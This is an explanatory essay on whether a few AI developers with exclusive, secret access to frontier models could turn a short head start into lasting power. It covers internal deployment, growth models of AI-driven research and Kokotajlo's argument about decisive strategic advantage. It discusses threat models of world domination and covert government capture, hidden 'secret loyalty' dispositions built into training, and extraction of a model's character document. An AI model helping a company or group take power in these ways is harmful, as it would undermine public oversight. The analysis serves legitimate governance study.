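# Control of Powerful AI by a Few Developers, and the Risk of a Secret Lead

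## What does it mean for a few people to control a powerful AI system?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. A handful of companies build such models, and a company's own staff are normally the first people to use a new one, and sometimes the only people. In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described a system called Model 2 in a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, generating data and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out on its own with software tools), and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not mean to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk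 Report* (2026) quotes a description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then the top model in Anthropic's range.

That edge was modest, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, for a time people inside the company had a better system than any it sold, and outsiders knew about it only because the company told them. Citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, Mills (2026) later reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Readers cannot check this. If it is even roughly right, it matters a good deal whether a private head start can become lasting power for a company, or for a few people inside it, and whether giving everyone access would prevent that.

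What Anthropic did with Model 2 is usually called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected developers to keep more and more of the strongest systems in-house, perhaps for as long as those systems are in use. Exclusive access is slightly different and means that only one organisation, or a few people in it, can use a given system *at full capability*. A company that sells a restricted version of a model and keeps the unrestricted version for itself has exclusive access, even if it has thousands of customers.

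### How a frontier model is made, and why so few can make one

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which training produces. In the first stage, the model predicts what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and computers adjust the weights a little after each error. In later stages, engineers shape its behaviour by training it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for passing tests. The company ends up with a set of files, and anyone who has those files and enough chips can run the model.

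The number of chips a company has matters, because a model needs them for training and again for every copy that runs. Researchers call this processing power compute. A company with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many copies, or let each copy work longer on each problem.

Emails between OpenAI's founders, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, show when compute began to decide who could compete. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the lab's research head, thought that powerful ideas came from top people and that big clusters of chips mattered less. By June 2017 he gave more weight to computing power. He explained that a large cluster used to let a lab run more experiments, but not a bigger one in the same time, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, and the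 smallest cluster that could compete grew 10 to 100 times larger. A month later OpenAI had 600 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had around 100,000.

Sutskever also guessed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The sums involved have since grown. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut in autumn 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), though not all of that will go on chips. A newcomer has to raise sums of this order and then hire from the small pool of people who know how to spend them well.

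Even the richest developers run short of computing power. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora in March 2026 because it wanted the chips for other work, including an unreleased model. The article infers that scarce compute probably also helped keep Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, off general sale, though Anthropic's stated reason was security. The inference is plausible, and it means that a developer can end up with exclusive access to a model without planning to.

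### Four kinds of control

"Controlling" a model may mean choosing what it learns to do, holding its weights, deciding who may use it, or deciding what outsiders hear about it. A developer that keeps a model to itself has all four kinds of control, so they are easy to confuse.

Control over training is the least visible to customers. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss extracted from Claude 4.5 Opus a long document that Anthropic had used to train the model's character, and Amanda Askell, an Anthropic ethicist, confirmed that it was real. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that when priorities conflict, the document puts safety and support for human oversight first, then ethics, then Anthropic's guidelines, and then helpfulness to businesses and individual users. A business that builds a product on Claude can give it many instructions,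 but those instructions apply within an order of priority that Anthropic chose. The published ranking is a fairly benign use of control over training, but a worrying use is to build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests.

Whoever holds a model's weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its refusals, and nobody else can switch it off. Some developers share this power by publishing open weights, which anyone may download and run. Most frontier companies instead sell API access, where customers pay to send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can limit or withdraw the service. A third option is staged access, where selected users get the model first and the public gets it later or never. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. It put Claude Opus 4.7 on general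 sale the same month, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own chart showed Opus 4.7 trailing Mythos.

When someone other than the developer is involved, the kinds of control no longer all belong to the same party. A paying customer can use a system without controlling it. On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped its subscribers from running Claude through outside agent programs such as OpenClaw, and R&D World quotes the company's explanation that it manages capacity "thoughtfully". Subscribers who relied on that arrangement for their work had no say in the decision. A customer can try distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy part of its ability. The customer owns the weights of the resulting imitation.

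If someone downloads a model's open weights, no company can cut them off or watch what the model does, but they still need the hardware to run it. A small firm may manage to run a few copies of a very large model, while the developer runs thousands. If the advantage comes from having thousands of copies working around the clock, the small firm gains little of it.

Developers can depend on others too. Three years after its founding, OpenAI was still renting machines from Google, although its founders had started the lab largely so that Google would not be first to AGI. In December 2018 Sam Altman, a leader of OpenAI, told Elon Musk that he was working on a deal to move the lab's computing to Microsoft.

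Inside a company, the four powers may also be held by different people, and the rules that divide those powers can leave gaps. When Altman sketched OpenAI's structure in November 2015, he proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent to *release* any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This was a serious safeguard for its time, but as worded it would not have limited a team that built such a technology and used it in-house.

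### Three kinds of secret

A company that controls what outsiders hear can hide that a capability exists, how it achieved the capability, or what it is doing with it.

Mythos was briefly a secret of the first kind. An online summary of Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Mythos Preview*, dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, 2026. About a month later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a misconfigured website exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including a draft announcement, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with select customers. Anthropic formally announced the model on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Staff therefore knew about it first, then some customers, then everyone. One forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, objects that partners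 had the model well before the public heard what risks it carried.

Secrets about method cover training data, algorithms and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed. Knowing that something is possible gives a rival reason to try it, and knowing the method also lets them skip most of the trial and error. Weiss's document was part of a method, and he recovered it from the finished product by questioning several copies of Claude and having them reconstruct the text together. Outsiders cannot do this with a model they can't access, so keeping a model internal protects the method as well as the capability.

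How a company uses a model is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to see. According to the August risk report, staff used Model 2 for coding, agentic work and data generation. Those categories are broad enough to include both routine bug fixes and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Stix and colleagues describe this sort of privileged use, especially in AI research, as a defining feature of internal deployment, and they acknowledge how little outsiders know about it. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside examiner with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems and records. A published list of models would not be a substitute, because it would disclose which models exist but not how the developer uses them.

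### Measuring how far ahead a developer is

One developer can be ahead of another in time or in capability. The time lead is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's present capability. The capability gap is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at the same moment. If L(t) is the leader's capability at time t and F(t) is the follower's, the capability gap is L(t) − F(t), and the time lead is the T for which F(t + T) = L(t).

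If the follower improves at a steady rate, the gap in capability is that rate multiplied by the length of the lead. With a six-month lead, the leader is 5 points ahead on some scale if the follower gains 10 points a year, and 20 points ahead if it gains 40. The capability gap can therefore grow fourfold while the lead stays at six months. Nobody can measure how many months ahead the leader is until the follower reaches the leader's present level, so any figure for a current lead is a forecast.

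Capability gaps between AI models can be measured today, but their size depends heavily on the test. R&D World tabulates the scores that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview. On USAMO 2026, a mathematics olympiad, Mythos scored 97.6, far above the 42.3 of Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, but only slightly above the 95.2 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos led Opus 4.6 by 24 points and GPT-5.4 by 20. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, all four models in the table scored within about three points of each other.

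The comparison with Opus 4.6 measures the internal-external gap, which is the difference between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one it offers the public. This gap can be very large even when the developer's lead over its rivals is small.

### Where the worry comes from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the standard terms for this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project might get so far ahead of the others that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Much of the book concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals, but if a project's owners controlled its system, they would hold the advantage.

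*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can build up without any AI system behaving badly. Under its scheme, a deliberate grab for power by people who hold a working model would count as misuse. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because a company may gain its position through ordinary commercial success and only later be run by people who want to exploit it.

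OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should control powerful AI before they had a company. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. The plan's two aims, building the technology first and then distributing it, were in tension.

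By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to pay for compute, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Elon Musk wanted majority equity and to be chief executive. On September 20, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, and said they shared that fear. They told him it would be a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the message.

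OpenAI published these emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to show. Even this selection includes a partial defence of Musk. A week earlier he had written that he would have initial control but that "this will change quickly", and he sketched a board of about sixteen on which his influence would fall to a quarter. Sutskever and Brockman did not trust that this would happen. In the same email, they also told Altman that they had been unable to trust his judgment fully, so their doubts were not only about Musk. Their test has lasted, and it judges an arrangement by what it would let someone do, whatever that person intends today.

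OpenAI faced a smaller version of the problem in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a prompt with fairly convincing prose. The lab withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version immediately and larger ones over the following months while watching for misuse. In August, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

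GPT-2 does not prove that holding models back is pointless, because the replica was cheap and nobody can copy a current frontier model for $50,000. The meaning of "release" has also changed. In 2019 it meant publishing the weights, after which OpenAI had no further say over the model. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a frontier model now, it usually offers access through an API and keeps the weights, control of the training and the right to refuse service.

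People who favour broad access see more danger in one group having sole possession of the strongest system, because it can use that system against everyone else. They want powerful systems to spread early enough that no group gets that far ahead. People who favour restriction answer that wide release also arms criminals and hostile states, and that a few holders under outside supervision are easier to keep in check than millions of users.

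## How could a short head start become a lasting advantage?

Leads of a few months are common in technology, and most of them disappear. The argument that AI could be an exception runs in four steps:

1. AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems.
2. The leading developer has the best system first, and can set it to work on research before anyone else can.
3. Its progress therefore accelerates before its rivals' progress does, and the gap in capability widens.
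4. Before the rivals catch up, the developer converts the gap into money, chips, weapons or political power, which it keeps after they do.

Having the best system first helps a developer only while outsiders can't use it. If the developer sells its best model at full capability the day training ends, rival labs can buy access and use it to speed up their own research. The argument for a lasting advantage therefore applies most clearly to a model that a company uses heavily in-house and does not sell.

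In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world if it chose to. He thought the chance of this depended mostly on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between competing projects. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time. Through the same four steps, a company could also gain a lasting advantage that falls far short of world domination, such as an unassailable position in one large market.

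The outcome also depends on what the AI systems are improving. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in software alone from wider loops in which AI systems also design better chips and eventually build more of them. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and an explosion involving the whole chain of production to spread power across many countries and industries. A company can rewrite its training code in its own data centres without outside help, but it needs suppliers all over the world to make more chips.

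### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project could get decisively ahead even if progress is gradual. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of everyone else, but at the speed he assumed, the equivalent lead is between 3 years and about 4 months. He thought a company might get that far ahead by living on investors' money and keeping its discoveries to itself. He saw at least a 30% chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in such a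 world.

He equates a six-month lead late in the process with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, which seems too high, because a 10- to 100-fold speed-up would turn six months into only 5 to 50 years. By his own rule, six months would be enough only if the speed-up were at least 60-fold.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake and withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If a company is 100 discoveries ahead in a field that makes 100 a year, it has a one-year lead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 100 discoveries give it a lead of only about five weeks, and it has to hoard ten times as many to stay a year ahead. If every project hoards everything, the leader's stock of extra discoveries grows but its time lead stays the same. If the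 leader makes only a tenth of its discoveries in-house and takes the rest from public research, its time lead shrinks sharply as the field accelerates.

Kokotajlo didn't abandon the conclusion entirely. He still thought that a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be enough. A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate depends on the time lead at all, or on the gap in what each side can do. Kokotajlo answered "maybe". If it depends on the gap, a lead that stays the same length could still become much more dangerous.

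### What a four-month lead is worth

How much the gap grows depends on how much each round of research yields. Let S be a developer's software level, roughly the capability it gets from a fixed number of chips, and let E be all the research effort it has put in so far. Suppose that

S = E^r

Then r is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Doubling all the work done to date makes the software four times better if r = 2, but only about 1.4 times better if r = 0.5.

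Now let AI systems do the research. Better software gives the developer more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt = kS = kE^r

Here k stands for the developer's chips and anything else that scales the pace. Dividing both sides by E gives the proportional growth rate of effort, kE^(r−1). If r is above 1, that rate rises as work accumulates, so growth is faster than exponential and, in the equation, becomes infinite at a finite date. If r is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each month.

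In this example, a follower makes exactly the same progress as the leader, four months later. In the table, m is the number of months left before the leader's growth becomes infinite, and t is the number of months since the leader started.

| r | Software level over time | Leader's level divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | proportional to 1/m² | ((m + 4)/m)², which is 1.8 at m = 12, 4 at m = 4 and 25 at m = 1 |
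| 1 | doubles every 4 months (assumed) | 2 throughout |
| 0.5 | proportional to t | t/(t − 4), which is 1.5 at month 12 and 1.09 at month 48 |

The time lead is four months in every row. With r = 2, those four months grow from a minor advantage into a 25-fold difference in software. The leader's advantage almost vanishes with r = 0.5, even if the follower does nothing special to catch up.

This illustration leaves out a lot, including the limits that keep anything real from becoming infinite. In it, both developers have the same chips and never run short of data or experiments, and neither leaks its model or copies the other's through theft or distillation. S measures only software, so a 25-fold lead in S doesn't mean 25 times the money or an army 25 times as large.

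The equation above also omits the time it takes to turn an improvement into a new model. It assumes that better software speeds up research at once, but in practice a company has to test an idea, train a successor on it and put that successor to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a related model. Its reproduction number, R, compares how much a gain in research ability adds to later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, a gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if R is below 1, it dies away. However much research a company does per month, a gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in each cycle. With R = 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it would take at least ten months to double.

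The length of a development cycle limits what a company can do with a four-month lead. If a full cycle takes six months, the follower reaches the leader's current position before the leader has finished another generation. The lead becomes much more valuable if AI also shortens the cycle, so a company trying to exploit its lead would have good reason to work on that.

### Is r above 1?

Nobody knows the value of r. On a steady path, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take efficiency and effort to be tripling every year, which gives r = 1, the boundary between the two kinds of growth.

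They acknowledge that the inputs are weak. Published estimates of software progress, measured by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, range from 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at frontier scale to tenfold for the whole process. If effort keeps tripling each year, those figures imply an r of about 0.8 to 2.1. In the table above, the gap slowly closes at the low end of that range and grows explosively at the high end.

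Research effort may also be growing faster than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown a hundredfold in six months. They don't know how large a part of total research spending this is. If it is large, effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and the true r is lower than their estimate unless software progress has sped up to match.

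In other industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes ever-growing research effort. AI progress could still accelerate, because AI can supply that effort itself, which better seeds could never do for plant breeders. But automating research wouldn't guarantee acceleration. If ideas get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, even a fully automated lab slows down. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines therefore wouldn't necessarily produce an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

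In Burtsev's model, returns can change over time. A field may amplify its own progress for a while, then run into harder problems and stop doing so until someone finds a new approach. A head start would matter most during a period of amplification, but a company might not be able to tell how long that period would last.

### Chips, experiments and human judgement

The growth model assumes that a better AI researcher always gets more done. The usual objection is that researchers also need things software can't produce, such as chips. A thousand excellent AI researchers sharing one cluster will spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

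Experiments take most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on the final training runs of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. They add that good data, chips to run the AI systems that do the research, and people with the "taste" to tell which ideas deserve a test could also be in short supply.

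It is hard to know how far research skill can substitute for compute. A better researcher might design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, or get more out of each result. Cunningham and colleagues review an earlier attempt to estimate this from how labs shift between staff and compute as prices change, but the results were inconclusive. They would like labs to randomly assign different amounts of staff and compute to groups and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive.

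Bottlenecks also appear within the research process. Suppose training a model has two parts, each half the cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that part almost free, the total cost would fall by almost half and then stop falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary gain a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and least where checking is expensive, such as inventing a new architecture.

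Claude now produces so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company presumably expects to keep people reviewing code at least some of the time for safety reasons, but nothing prevents it from letting models do more of the work. The general reply to bottleneck arguments is that each bottleneck slows the loop only until somebody automates or buys a way around it. This reply is strong for code review but much weaker for chips, which a company can't get by working harder on software.

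Two members of the Cunningham team work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. In a July note for METR (2026), they reviewed the bottlenecks, did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That seems right, although being unable to rule out such an acceleration is not the same as having evidence for it.

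### Is AI already accelerating AI research?

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report that Willison (2026) reproduces. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about these tools, guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had a head start, using the new model heavily before customers could.

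Researchers' spending on AI measures how much they use it, but is a weak guide to how much faster they make discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues collect several attempts to measure that speedup. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported gain of about fourfold at the company. Anthropic's engineers were also merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These numbers can't all be measures of research speed. More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more ideas, and people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

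Tests of the models themselves give mixed evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is a necessary skill for research, but in this test someone else has already had the idea and shown that it works.

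METR tested AI models on a task closer to original research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speed-up. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, mostly spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version to start from and a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay for about a 4% speed-up at the human rate, but they made only small contributions.

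Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer a comparison that may explain the mixed results. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, they liken an AI agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, but people still have to pick the rest. If the comparison holds, an agent will do much better on code that nobody has tuned than on code that experts have worked on for years. Frontier labs have both kinds, so one impressive result is weak evidence of how much agents help on average. Each new model can also find harder improvements, so a contest from March 2026 may be a poor guide to models released since.

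Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research (r), how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better software. If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises about 6.5 points each time software efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). With r = 1, each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

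They estimate from the gains engineers report that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched, which puts the product at roughly 0.6. By this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development, but each round of gains leads to a smaller one.

This is the best single estimate available, but it is sensitive to its inputs. If annual software progress is tenfold rather than threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop, at 9%, is already past it. But the 9% comes from engineers' own reports, which may be too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the 15% threshold. The team itself calls the calculation rough and thinks the 9% figure has been rising lately. A reasonable reading is that the loop is probably below the threshold today, but nobody could say with confidence how far below.

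A head start can matter even below the threshold. With the product at 0.6, a company with a better model still gets some extra research out of it, but that alone doesn't make the lead snowball.

### Can rivals catch up by spending more or working together?

In the worked example, the follower has the same chips as the leader and learns nothing from anyone else, but a real rival may be rich enough to buy more chips. If r = 1 and software doubles every four months, a follower who starts four months behind, with enough extra chips to go 25% faster, catches up after sixteen months. With r = 2, the same follower has to move early. To reach the limit when the leader does, it needs to go a third faster if the leader has twelve months left, twice as fast with four months left, and five times as fast with one. These figures are optimistic for the follower, because they assume that research speeds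 up in full proportion to the extra chips. Still, if money can buy the chips, a rival or a government that notices in time could cancel a modest lead. Secrecy would help the leader here mainly by delaying discovery.

Critics of Kokotajlo's original argument said that one project can't plausibly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar argument since his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, saying that growth comes from many small improvements spread through the economy. Kokotajlo replied that the leader doesn't need to out-innovate everyone, because it can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, while each rival has the public discoveries and fewer secret ones. This is a good reply as long as the rivals also keep secrets from one another.

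Rivals that share their work may together become the leader. Kokotajlo replied that a coalition is hard to run because AI research depends on exceptional people talking face to face, and that a successful coalition is simply another project with a decisive advantage. The first argument is weaker now, because compute matters so much that rivals could pool chips under a contract without their best people ever sharing an office. The second is true but doesn't address the danger, which is smaller when a dozen companies have to agree on what to do than when one company can act alone.

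Burtsev's work gives another reason to think that secrecy can hurt the lab that practices it. The mechanism is his, but the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an advance within each of two labs reproduces at 0.7 of its strength in the next cycle, so neither lab can sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, a gain circulating between them reproduces at 1.1, and both labs accelerate. If one lab then stops publishing but keeps reading the other's papers, both fall back to 0.7. In a field with many labs, the others would keep sharing, and the secretive lab could still benefit from their work. A lab that contributes little therefore loses least by hoarding its advances, while a dominant lab that stops publishing risks slowing the progress it depends on.

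A leader that wants revenue faces a similar tension. Kokotajlo thought that a leading lab could survive for about five years on money from investors or a parent company, as DeepMind had done under Google. But AI companies' budgets are far larger now than in 2019, and a company that needs customers has to offer them a good product. If it sells its best model, rivals can use it to help with their own research. It could sell a weaker version instead, but that works only while the weaker version is still better than what competitors offer.

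### Turning better software into power

Even if everything described so far happens in the leader's favor and its software is far better than anyone else's for a few months, the leader still has to gain something that will outlast that lead.

The most familiar route is reinvesting revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips make better models. They say this is plainly happening already within individual firms. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, takes the idea further, arguing that if AI can do most or all labour, economic power will depend largely on how much AI a country or company can run. A leader could then use a temporary advantage in software to buy a lasting advantage in chips. But it would have to buy the chips while chipmakers still had capacity to sell, and rivals who could see its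 orders would be bidding for the same supply.

For now, the wider economy is responding slowly to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The models improved enormously in that time, but businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

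The acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems learn fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues show that software progress could accelerate by itself while the abilities that matter in most of the economy improved at their old pace. A company in that position would be far ahead at making models efficient, but only somewhat ahead at running a factory or winning a negotiation.

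The two main versions of the argument also make different assumptions about the wider economy. In the fast version, one company's software improves explosively inside its own data centres. This gives the company a large lead in research, but shipyards, courts and power stations still work at their usual speed. Kokotajlo's historical comparison assumes that the whole economy speeds up 10 to 100 times. Only then is a lead of a few months like being decades ahead in the age of steam, when the leading countries had built their ships and not just designed them. Without that speed-up, a company with designs for a better weapon and four months to use them may not finish the first production line. So an advocate can't simply combine the concentration of power in the fast version with the military superiority in Kokotajlo's comparison.

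Some kinds of power need very little physical construction. Mowshowitz lists decisive cyber weapons, drone swarms and new forms of electromagnetic pulse, and a company could deploy only the cyber weapons without building anything physical. Persuasion and financial trading also need little construction. If a short lead in software does turn into lasting power, it will probably start with activities like these, which work over existing networks.

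Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose forecast of gradual progress Kokotajlo had borrowed, agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes. But he doubted that a smaller body such as a company could do it. A country already has an army, factories and a tax base that a lead in software could strengthen. Kokotajlo answered that he imagined a company gaining control of the US government from within, through lobbying and activism that its technology had made far more effective. He had never pictured it fighting the United States.

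## How large are today's leads, and how much of them is hidden?

Among models that outsiders can test, no company stays in the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

Turnover this fast rules out a long public lead, but it is a poor guide to how far apart the companies are. If two equally good companies each release a model every four months, two months apart, the top place changes hands every two months even though neither company's research is behind. A company can also wait to release a finished, better model until the week after a rival overtakes it, so its time in second place may reflect only its release schedule.

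Lags are more informative. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Both figures measure past gaps between individual models. A Chinese company whose model is four months behind may be much further behind in the number of copies it can run, because China still trails in chip production (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*).

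Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run was a real sacrifice, and a closer race makes that sacrifice look bigger. He also knows Anthropic's unreleased work far better than OpenAI's. Lifland (2026), a critic of the essay, still agrees with him on the rough scale, arguing in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making very powerful AI safe would take many years of slower progress and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

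### How a lead leaks

Leads stay this short partly because know-how spreads between companies. The oldest way this happens is through people changing jobs. Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, which is now OpenAI's closest rival. A contract can stop departing employees from taking documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. California, where both companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

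Companies also reveal their methods by publishing them. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. Developers have since become more guarded. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method.

Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) is the method of catching up that American companies complain about most. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly by distilling American models without permission. According to NDTV, Trump administration officials and US security agencies have made similar accusations, though by September 2026 the administration had held back from sanctions. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls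 at the time, so it had a reason to stress how much its rivals were taking. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves a follower.

Theft of weights would be the most damaging leak, because a thief with enough chips could use the whole model immediately. The best-known leak of weights so far involved a model that was not secret. Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone with access had posted the files publicly. Anthropic is spending heavily to prevent a similar leak. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

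The last route is the knowledge that something can be done, which requires no contact between the two sides. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, "was going to fall". In September 2026 he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers on a version of it, Alpöge in a personal capacity. OpenAI announced its own result on a forced version of the problem the same day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

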